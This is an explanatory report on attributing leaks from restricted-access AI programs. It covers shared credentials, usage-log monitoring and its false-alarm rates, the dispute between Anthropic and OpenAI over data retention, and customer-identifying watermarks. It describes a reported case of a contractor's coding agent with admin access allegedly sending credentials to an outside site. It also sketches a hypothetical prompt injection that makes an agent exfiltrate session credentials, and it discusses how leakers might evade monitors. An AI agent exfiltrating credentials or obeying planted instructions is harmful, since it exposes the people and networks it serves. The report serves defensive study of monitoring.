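If each analyst had a separate login, the log would point to one account. Its owner could still say that a colleague used her unlocked computer or that malware took over her session. A hardware key makes some of these explanations less plausible, because an outsider would have needed either the key or an already open session. Investigators would then know whom to question first and which laptop to examine.

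Even then, they would know only whose account requested the exploit. If the analyst attached it to an internal ticket that 40 colleagues could open, any of them could have leaked it. The account is a good place to start investigating an access leak, because the leak happened through it, but someone who never logged in to the model can leak an artifact several steps later.

Banning API keys does not fully solve the problem of shared access. The bank could build an internal web page where the twelve analysts type their questions, and the page could send every request under its own workload identity. The developer might then see only one program making requests. Unless the page passed along the analysts' names, only the bank's records could show who asked what.

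### Credentials given to AI agents

People can also give their credentials to an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that WIRED magazine reported on October 29, based on unnamed sources. A contractor for the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

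According to the sources, the contractor gave the agent login credentials so it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent then had administrative access and could bypass the normal login controls. It ran for two months on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. The system held information that several intelligence agencies use and that officials must review before releasing.

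The agent, which needed internet access for its work, appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. A US standards agency had flagged that site as high risk, and a flaw there could have let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. The sources contain no report that any hacker did so.

Accenture denied the allegations, telling WIRED that they "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems. Because the allegations came from unnamed sources and Accenture did not say who carried out the investigation, it is hard to tell from outside what happened.

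In the reported incident, the contractor was accused of sharing access to a Pentagon system with an ordinary AI agent. No restricted model was leaked, but the same kind of sharing could happen in a restricted-access program. An analyst might sign in with a hardware key and then leave an agent running in the open session. If the agent visited a malicious page, hidden instructions might cause it to send the session's credentials to a thief. The developer might notice a sudden change in the account's traffic, but its log would still show the analyst's name, even if she did not know what the agent had done.

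Passkeys and security keys would not prevent this, because the analyst really did log in. Outbound network controls could prevent it if they stopped the agent from contacting the thief's site, but Anthropic relies on customers to attest that they have these controls. Anthropic may also have to rely on customers to report what went wrong. Federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but WIRED's sources said Accenture did not initially report this one to the government.

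## What usage logs can detect and prove

A developer can monitor its usage log for signs of misuse, or wait until something leaks and search the log for the account that received it. Monitoring works best against an outsider with a stolen login, who will probably behave differently from the account's owner. Searching is more useful when an approved analyst has made only normal-looking requests and one of his files later turns up on a criminal forum.

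### What a log contains

Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* describes a record that business customers can search for logins, chats, file activity and administrative changes. Each entry lists the time, the organization and the actor, such as a signed-in user or an API key. For users and keys, it also lists the network address and the browser or program used. A separate export, described in Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, adds a device ID when one is available.

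These records show that an account started a chat, but not what anyone wrote in it. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve the content separately. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, that content includes prompts, responses and tool calls (steps an AI agent takes outside the conversation, such as running a command). On the platform where programmers connect their own software to Claude, the activity feed leaves out exchanges with the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. A bank that runs its own scanning tool there would have to store the prompts itself or depend on Anthropic's copy. Agreements differ on how long Anthropic keeps that copy and who holds it.

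Logs of agents need more detail, because one request can set off hundreds of actions. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors agents on more than 7,200 computers at Uber. It records the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and each tool call with its result. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent reads the computer's login keys and contacts a website. An ordinary security log would show the file access and the connection, and Uber's log would also show that the user had asked only for a summary.

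### Linking sessions and accounts

Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an OpenAI manager's example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender might ask either question, but the two together could be part of an attack.

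Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans.

Both developers therefore want to analyze related activity together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives similar reasons, citing examples such as people who repeatedly probe the company's safeguards or disguise threats as routine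 research.

A monitoring system can link log entries only if they have something in common, such as a user ID, device, network address or payment method. It can then put the entries in order and evaluate the whole sequence. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises customers to match records by user ID instead of email address, because the ID stays the same when someone's email changes. Linking is much harder if two analysts at different banks split a set of questions and use their own devices, because the only connection between their accounts might be the subject of the questions.

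The system also has to look back far enough to connect actions taken on different days. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company in which an insider copies files one day, compresses them the next, and moves them to a cloud folder on the third, so a reviewer who looks at one day at a time never sees the whole theft.

### Signs of a stolen or shared account

A thief with a stolen API key can use the model for free and hide their identity, because the log attributes the activity to the key's owner. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who used one victim's key for about three weeks. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Another criminal, who wanted an unreleased Claude model, attacked about thirty AI companies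 in four days but never got one.

Typical warning signs are an unfamiliar device, a network address outside the company, activity in the middle of the night and a sudden jump in usage. Unfamiliar devices or addresses might have exposed the people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, even though their prompts were reportedly harmless.

Heavy sharing can also show up as an unusual mix of unrelated work on one account. Anthropic found an account that relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Its logins came through proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. Two colleagues sharing a login in the same office, on the same project, would be much harder to spot.

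An alarm can correctly detect an attack but point to the wrong person. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in as that employee. Flynt tested ten language models as investigators, and the weaker ones noticed the attack but misclassified the victim. A human investigator who trusts the name on the account could make the same mistake.

### Why most alarms are false

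In a hypothetical program with 10,000 vetted users, five are leakers. A detector catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. On average, it will flag 4.5 leakers and about 100 honest users, so only about 4% of the users it flags will be leakers.

The detector is still useful because it narrows 10,000 people down to about 104, each of whom is about 86 times as likely to be a leaker as a user chosen at random. Being flagged justifies a closer look at someone's records but not an accusation, since accusing everyone on the list would mean accusing about 22 innocent people for each leaker.

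The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Leakers among 10,000 users | Honest users wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 99.5 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.01%, by requiring two independent alarms | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |

The last row shows why investigators want several kinds of evidence. Each of its two detectors has the original error rates, but very few honest users set off both by chance. Real signals are rarely so independent. A single business trip could set off three alarms if an honest analyst uses a new laptop on a hotel network at 3 a.m.

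The table's figures are also for a single check of each user. A detector that runs every day can falsely flag more honest users with each run.

### How well detectors do in tests

Companies rarely share records of real insiders, so many researchers use CERT, a collection of synthetic logins, emails and file accesses. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five experts to rate the realism of data samples from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, while data from a competition between teams of students averaged 4.25. They also trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on more realistic simulated companies, where three of the four flagged everything as an attack.

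CERT also contains far too many malicious insiders. Beadles and Cain (2026) used a version with 99 malicious users and 2,000 normal ones in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*. That is about one in 21, compared with one in 2,000 in the example above. Beadles and Cain treat CERT as a controlled setting for studying how detectors behave, and caution against using it to predict performance in a real company.

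Even on this data, a detector can raise many false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that its system cut them from about 80 a day to 6.3 on a version of CERT with 1,000 users. At the same rate, a program with 10,000 users would get about 63 a day. Another detector in the comparison raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but caught almost nobody. The paper wrongly describes CERT as real company data, which makes its results sound more realistic than they are.

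Language models have also raised many false alarms. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on logs that contained four threats among 381 normal entries. Both models found all four threats, but the better one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal entries, so only about one in eleven of its alarms was correct.

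Uber's system did better on a test of attacks involving AI agents. It caught 67% of 42 malicious tasks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless ones. But the test is too small to show that the system would avoid the problem in the example. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would still have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 of them.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most realistic evidence. It describes a detector that Google has used since 2018, which learns which documents, databases and internal sites an employee would normally open, given the person's role, projects and colleagues, and scores how unusual each access is. In a test, 15 employees posed as malicious insiders and searched for sensitive material with their own logins, amid the normal activity of more than 100,000 staff. Investigators who audited the ten people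 ranked most suspicious each day would have found three or four of the 15.

Ten audits a day cover less than 0.01% of Google's workforce. At the same rate, 10,000 vetted users would get about one audit a day, or 365 a year, to look for five leakers. The test results also depend on the assumption that investigators recognize every attacker they audit, so real results could be worse.

Google's detector can't find misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, such as an employee opening sensitive files that belong to his own project. This is a serious problem for restricted-access programs, because an analyst approved to ask a model for exploits may make the same requests whether or not he later leaks the results. A 90% detection rate is probably far too optimistic for such an analyst.

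### Searching backwards from a leaked file

Starting from a leaked file avoids much of the base-rate problem, because investigators look for a particular text instead of judging everyone's behavior. If the bank's exploit appears on a forum, the developer can search earlier outputs for distinctive fragments, such as an odd variable name or an unusual comment. Fragments work better than the whole file, since a leaker may have changed a few lines. If a long passage matches output sent to only one account, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

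A leaked exploit is harder to find in the logs if an agent wrote it through dozens of small edits, because the finished text never appears in one place. Investigators would have to replay the edits to rebuild it. A leaker could also ask another model to rewrite the code, leaving investigators only the underlying technique to search for. Several honest customers who scanned the same program might have received that technique too.

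If a search of the logs finds no match for a file, the file may still have come from the model. The developer may have deleted the output, or nobody may have recorded it. Anthropic's activity feed, for example, starts when a customer turns it on and leaves out most earlier events.

### What happens outside the log

Once an exploit is on the analyst's laptop, he can copy it to a USB stick, photograph the screen or read it aloud to a friend. The developer's log records none of this. His employer might notice the USB stick but would be unlikely to notice the photograph or the conversation.

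People can also copy outputs in bulk. Anthropic found that some resellers of Claude access secretly saved their customers' exchanges, which AI companies then bought as training data. Investigators could use Anthropic's log to trace a reseller's account, but not to identify who later bought the transcripts.

Access records are less helpful when many people had a good reason to open a file, such as an exploit attached to an internal ticket. An unusual action can shorten the list of suspects. In 2017, US investigators looking into a leaked intelligence report checked who had printed it and found that Reality Winner was one of those people. A list of viewers may also be wrong. Anthropic warns that a "viewed" entry means only that an app loaded the content, sometimes in the background. An app can also show a saved copy without creating a new entry.

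### Whether the log can be trusted

A log is weak evidence if the suspect, or someone trying to frame the suspect, could have changed it. A common protection is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider for safekeeping.

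Investigators also need to know who has looked at the records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that a tamper-proof log records each time Anthropic's reviewers open a customer's retained conversations. A customer's search of its own compliance records also creates an entry. Uber's system collects agent records once an hour from files on employees' computers, so an insider who controls a computer might be able to alter the files before the next collection.

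Logs can also name the wrong person by mistake. Anthropic warns that its own automated processes sometimes appear under a user's name. Teams that share one login regularly create the same kind of error. Google's researchers tested their detector on simulated logs that credited some events to the wrong people. The detector could still find some attacks with very few audits when fewer than 1% of events had the wrong name, but it did worse as errors increased.

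In the bank's case, an intact log with a long exact match would be strong evidence that a particular account received the exploit at a particular time. Investigators would also need evidence that the account's owner made the request herself, and evidence of what she did with the exploit afterward, such as an email to the buyer or a payment.

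## Keeping logs without exposing defenders' code

The log entry that could trace a leaked exploit to an account also contains the exploit. To get useful help from a model, a bank's analyst may have pasted in source code, described the servers that run it, and asked about an unfixed flaw. Anyone who breaks into the model developer's logs could get all of this, along with similar material from every other customer.

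The damage from a break-in depends partly on how long the developer keeps its logs. Project Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in its first six months, or about 16,000 every 30 days on average. Some may never have appeared in Anthropic's logs, and software makers will have fixed others, but a thief would need only a few useful ones. Two years of logs would hold about 24 times as much text as 30 days of logs, though the older flaws in them would be worth less.

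Logs can cause problems even if nobody steals them. A testing firm may have promised its clients not to share details of their networks. Anthropic reported in September that companies have to tell all their customers and update contracts when a new vendor starts holding customer data. Many companies must also restrict who sees certain information, such as privileged legal documents, so an Anthropic employee who opened a suspicious exchange might have no right to read it.

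Courts can demand stored data too. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September 2026, describes a court order in the New York Times' copyright suit that required OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.

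Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic keeps files that a customer uploads through its Files API until the customer deletes them, even under a ZDR agreement. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. OpenAI also collects account details and usage statistics, which can show that a customer used a model but not for what purpose.

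### The dispute over 30-day logs

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. It now keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The class includes the Claude Fable models, which are generally available and share an underlying model with the restricted Mythos versions but have more safeguards. Consumers were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their chats. Organizations with ZDR had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new models.

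Anthropic wanted the logs so it could spot attacks spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike its data retention rule, and that the company could suffer commercially unless competitors adopted a similar one. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reported that Anthropic still considered the rule essential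 for detecting coordinated attacks.

OpenAI took a different approach on August 19, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related exchanges without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The text stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's, where it is encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September and to publish a technical white paper. The Stack reported that on August 20, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote that his company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers.

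Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, together with Claude Fable 5.1. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready, and Anthropic later extended this exemption to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the temporary exemption mainly to customers' internal business applications and allows Anthropic to withdraw it, for instance after misuse.

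Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. But the customers also had specific legal concerns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* described months of work with eight members of a risk center for large financial institutions. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

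Anthropic's temporary exemption from its data retention requirement names only Fable models. Users of restricted models therefore gained less than Willing (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which describes Anthropic as backing away from the requirement. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program still requires retention, with exceptions, because all three of its tiers include Mythos models. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for at least 30 days. A bank in the program might be able to use zero data retention (ZDR) for its work with Fable, but someone would still have to keep logs of its work with Mythos.

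### Where the two systems stand in December 2026

With EFS, customers can keep the logs themselves. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS is in public beta, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It is available on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft Foundry will follow. Anthropic sends setup instructions to eligible organizations, so customers may not be able to turn it on at will.

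PSP is also past the preview stage. In late November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage. The documentation also refers to a setup guide and the promised technical white paper, so OpenAI appears to have produced the paper. Neither company appears to have published how many customers use its system or how much misuse the system has caught. As of early September, neither had published an independent audit of its system's design.

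### Logs that the developer holds

Suppose the bank's analyst asks a Mythos model for an exploit. By default, Anthropic stores the request and the answer, and its automated systems examine them alongside other traffic. If the systems flag nothing, no employee can read the exchange, and Anthropic deletes it after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

If the systems flag the exchange, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Anthropic may then keep it for up to two years under its general policy. Anthropic receives the alert and decides whether to question the bank, restrict the account or do nothing.

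This design works best when the customer is the one leaking, since the bank can't edit or delete Anthropic's copy and may not know that anyone is reading it. Its main weakness is that Anthropic deletes the exchange after thirty days unless its systems flag it. They may well not flag it, because the bank has permission to write exploits. Thirty days may be long enough to spot an attack in progress, but many leaks will surface later. For example, the exploit might appear on a criminal forum six weeks after the model wrote it.

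### Logs that the customer holds

Under EFS, the exchange goes into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then scan a rolling window of the bank's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic runs these systems for customers who buy from it directly. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs them, and the data never leaves its environment.

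When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security staff can download it from their storage or feed it into their existing alarm software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the staff have to look up the conversations in the bank's own logs. Anthropic says the flags go straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do next. Its announcement does not mention Anthropic's staff receiving a copy.

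OpenAI's version for ZDR customers stores the text in the same place, but the bank gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can restrict the account based on that information. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can investigate with its own records and choose what to share in an appeal.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who argued that OpenAI keeps the alert but leaves the case with the customer. In his view, Anthropic, whose June rule then still applied to everyone, wanted enough text to investigate for itself. He also pointed out that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. "Zero" retention therefore describes only what the developer keeps, and the customer takes over the records and the work of investigating them.

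Handing that work to the bank has two benefits. The bank's staff know which tests their managers authorized, so they can dismiss a false alarm that would puzzle a reviewer at Anthropic. The bank can also choose to keep its logs for a year. If it does, and it cooperates with investigators, they could trace an exploit that surfaces long after a developer would have deleted its 30-day copy.

Having each customer store its own logs also means a thief who breaks into one store gets only that customer's secrets. But a small testing firm may protect its storage less well than Anthropic would. The monitoring software also needs access to every participating customer's store, so an attacker who took control of that software might still be able to read many of them.

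### Logs encrypted under the customer's keys

A customer that doesn't want to run its own storage can leave the logs with the developer and keep control of the encryption key. The developer holds encrypted text that its staff can't read. When the monitoring software needs to examine an exchange, it sends a decryption request to the customer's key service. OpenAI's instructions for its general key-management feature, for example, require the customer to let OpenAI call both the "encrypt" and "decrypt" operations on the customer's service.

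The alarm works as it does for OpenAI's ZDR customers. The bank gets the details, while OpenAI gets the category and severity and decides whether to restrict access. Unlike a customer with its own storage, the bank can't necessarily delete the text, but it can make the text unreadable by withdrawing permission to use the key.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". The developer's software has to read the text to check it, even if the logs are in the customer's own storage. The customer has to trust that the software does only what the developer says and that nobody will quietly change it.

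Hardware can replace some of that trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure, discusses two techniques. With confidential computing, a chip processes data in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the machine produces cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. A bank could combine them by configuring its key service to unlock logs only for a program that an auditor has inspected.

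Each update to the program would then need a new inspection, and developers have good reason to update misuse detectors often. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems. Appeals are difficult because the developer's staff can't see the exchange that set off the alarm unless the customer shows it to them.

After written notice, OpenAI can also make a customer's use of a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). It can then keep encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it, an arrangement it calls Private Retention.

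| | Developer holds readable logs | Customer holds the logs | Developer holds logs under the customer's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's 30-day default | EFS; OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | PSP with OpenAI storage, as previewed in August |
| Who can read the text | Automated systems; approved reviewers after a flag | The customer; automated systems | The customer; automated systems while the key works |
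| Who gets the alarm | The developer | The customer; with PSP, OpenAI also gets category and severity | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who decides what to do | The developer | The customer; with PSP, OpenAI can also restrict access | OpenAI decides on access, the customer on its own investigation |
| If the customer is the leaker | It can't alter the logs, but most disappear after 30 days | It can ignore the alarm or delete the logs | It can withdraw the key |

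### When the alarm reaches the leaker

At the eight-person testing firm, the administrator of the Claude account might also handle security alerts. If she is selling exploits and the monitoring system flags her work, an alert sent only to the customer would reach her. She would learn that something in her recent work looked suspicious, and she could change her methods or delete the records.

A large bank has more people but can have the same problem. In most companies the security team monitors everyone else, but in a restricted cyber program it often includes the people who use the model. The analyst who leaked the exploit may sit next to the colleague who reads the alerts, or may take shifts reading them himself.

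OpenAI's category-and-severity signal keeps it from depending entirely on the customer, but the signal provides little evidence of a leak because approved penetration testers routinely do work that looks like an attack. Suppose that in a given month, 90% of leakers set off a high-severity cyber signal, but so do 60% of honest testers. In a program with five leakers among 10,000 users, the signal would raise the chance that a particular user is a leaker from 0.05% to 0.075%. That increase would hardly justify calling the user, let alone suspending them.

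A developer also cannot compare such a signal with a leaked file. If the exploit turns up on a forum, OpenAI might know that 40 organizations triggered cyber signals that month, but it would have no stored outputs to search for the exploit's odd variable name. It would have to rely on each organization to search its own logs and report the results honestly.

### Answers to the problem

Often the leaker will be a single employee, and the employer will want to catch him. A bank, for example, can send alerts to an internal audit team that has no access to the model, and keep its logs in storage that the analysts can't erase. If a thief has stolen an analyst's credentials, the bank is the right recipient for the alert because it can ask the analyst whether the activity was hers. These measures don't help if a company protects its employee to avoid embarrassment, or is too small to have anyone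 independent to review the alerts.

Under the temporary Fable exemption, Anthropic still checks all traffic in real time and can act against an account. It can therefore stop a plainly malicious request even when it stores nothing, but these checks don't help against an approved analyst who leaks the answer to a routine request.

When OpenAI suspects severe misuse, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, then keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. OpenAI calls this Safety Retention, and it has to notify the customer in writing beforehand. An innocent company would probably want this notice, but it would also warn anyone misusing the model to stop. The new logs also wouldn't contain the exploit that caused the suspicion, because OpenAI never kept it.

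A developer could instead ask the customer to hand over its records after a leak. In OpenAI's preview, customers "can choose" to share information. An honest customer that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree. But a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt, since the records might contain client secrets that the customer has no right to disclose.

Customers could also hand over altered records. As a partial remedy, the developer could keep a hash of every exchange while the customer keeps the text. If the customer later produced its logs, the developer could recompute the hashes and see whether anyone had changed or removed an entry. The hashes wouldn't reveal the customer's code. The developer could also check a leaked file against the hashes without the customer's help, but only if the file was an exact copy of a complete response, because changing one character changes the hash.

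Hashing short fragments would make an edited file recognizable, but it would also weaken the bank's privacy, since anyone with the hashes could test guesses about what the bank had typed. A customer could still defeat the scheme by deleting all the records, but the gap would be harder to explain than a log that showed nothing suspicious. Neither company mentioned such a scheme when it announced its system.

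The best design depends on whether the customer has someone who can independently investigate the people using the model. A large bank usually does, so it can reasonably hold its own logs. An individual researcher doesn't, and because he is the customer, an alarm about him sent only to the customer would go to him. Anthropic's current rules partly follow this division, because EFS is for enterprises and the 30-day rule still applies to other subscribers. But they treat an eight-person firm with an enterprise account the same as a bank.

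## Watermarks that identify the customer

If a customer such as a bank keeps its own logs, the developer has nothing to search when an exploit turns up on a forum. A per-customer watermark would let the developer test the leaked file to identify the customer it came from. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's wording that differs for each customer. The developer would need only the leaked text and its secret keys, so the test could still work years after everyone had deleted the logs.

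No restricted-access program appears to say that it uses watermarks that identify the customer. Anthropic's Mythos models carry a simpler watermark, which can show that Claude probably helped write a text but not which customer received it.

### How a key changes the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark influences choices that most readers wouldn't care about, such as whether "grey" or "overcast" follows "The weather today was cold and".

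*BiMark* (2025) describes a pioneering method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then makes the favoured ones somewhat more likely. The division changes at every step, so "grey" may be favoured after one phrase and unfavoured after another. A reader without the key sees ordinary prose, but someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the favoured tokens in the text.

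Suppose that the key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each step and that the program multiplies the odds of picking a favoured token by seven. If the favoured tokens would together have had a probability of one-half, they now have seven-eighths. The boost does much less when one token already has a 98% chance, as happens when almost nothing else would be correct. If that token is favoured, the model would almost certainly have picked it anyway. If it isn't, the chance of picking a favoured token rises only from about 1% to about 7%. Averaged over the two cases, about 53% of such picks are favoured, compared with 50% by chance. In a text with equal numbers of open and nearly forced choices, about 70% of the tokens would be favoured.

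Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. To choose each token, SynthID-Text draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, rather than boosting favoured tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which the key helps decide the winners. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely as it would have been without the watermark, so the quality of the text should not suffer.

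### The watermark Claude already has

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced the watermark on August 14 as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It says neither the mark nor the key contains anything that could identify a user, an organization or a chat. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the marked models, on Anthropic's own platform and through its cloud partners. If the bank's analyst leaked a long report by one of these models, Anthropic could probably tell that Claude had written some of it, but any Claude customer could be the source.

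The mark may not even distinguish a restricted Mythos model from a public Claude model. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for Claude's mark without the key. In the main experiment, Claude wrote a sentence containing a 40-digit number and then chose a fruit from a list. If a watermark was active, changing the end of the number should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction across many sentences. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a large shift, while two models that Anthropic had not yet marked did not. After Anthropic marked one of the two, Sonnet 5, it showed a shift closely resembling Fable's (correlation 0.86), as would be expected if the models share keys.

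The evidence is suggestive, but the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests in the main experiment and the refusals clustered around certain numbers. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as marked, showed no clear shift. The experiments compared models rather than customers, so they can't be used to check Anthropic's statement that the mark contains nothing about the user.

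OpenAI did not list watermarks among Daybreak's controls in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, OpenAI partnered with Google in May to put SynthID marks in its images, and Anthropic's commitment stood out for emphasizing text. Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026).

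Anthropic could in principle use its watermark to identify customers by giving each one a different key. It would first have to tell customers in its restricted program that the promise of an untraceable watermark no longer applied to them. They might accept this more readily than 30-day logs, since a watermark doesn't require Anthropic to store any of their code.

### Testing a leaked text

Suppose a leaked text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are favoured under a particular key. If the text has nothing to do with that key, the share of favoured tokens should be close to γ, the share expected by chance. The test score is

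z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured tokens minus the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of favoured tokens typically varies by chance. For a text of 150 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected number is 75 and the standard deviation is about 6.1. If the text has 105 favoured tokens, it has 30 more than expected, so z is about 4.9.

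The more keys the developer tries, the higher the score has to be. In an example from Every, seven of the eight swappable words in a short paragraph match the key. An unmarked paragraph would match at least that well 3.5% of the time, so if a developer with 200 customers tried all 200 keys, about seven innocent customers would match by chance. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows mathematically how the upper limit on false detections rises with the number of keys.

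A simple correction is to divide the total risk the developer will accept by the number of keys. If the developer wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of accusing any innocent customer, each of the 200 tests can have a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 2 million. That requires a z-score of about 4.9. The table shows the length at which an average marked text reaches the required score, with γ = 0.5 and the same total risk.

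| Keys tested | z needed | Tokens if 70% are favoured | Tokens if 53% are favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | about 90 | about 3,800 |
| 200 | 4.9 | about 150 | about 6,700 |
| 5,000 | 5.5 | about 190 | about 8,400 |

A developer could give a separate key to each of 5,000 users instead of each of 200 organizations, and the texts needed to identify the source would have to be only about a quarter longer. This would avoid some of the trouble with twelve analysts who look like one customer, as long as each analyst used a separate login. The share of favoured tokens affects the required length far more. A share of 53% is only 3 points above chance, while 70% is 20 points above it. The required length grows with the square of that ratio, so a text with a 53% share must be about 44 times as long as one with a 70% share.

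Because scores vary, about half of marked texts at these lengths would still score too low to be detected. To detect 95% of marked texts with 200 keys, the developer would need about 260 tokens if 70% of them were favoured, or about 11,900 if 53% were.

The formula can also make a match look stronger than it is. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found in large-scale experiments that when the permitted rate of false alarms was very low, the usual thresholds produced far more of them than intended. In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the z-test wrongly flagged 2.4%, 6.8% and 11.2% of 500 texts at three settings, each time more than the theory predicted.

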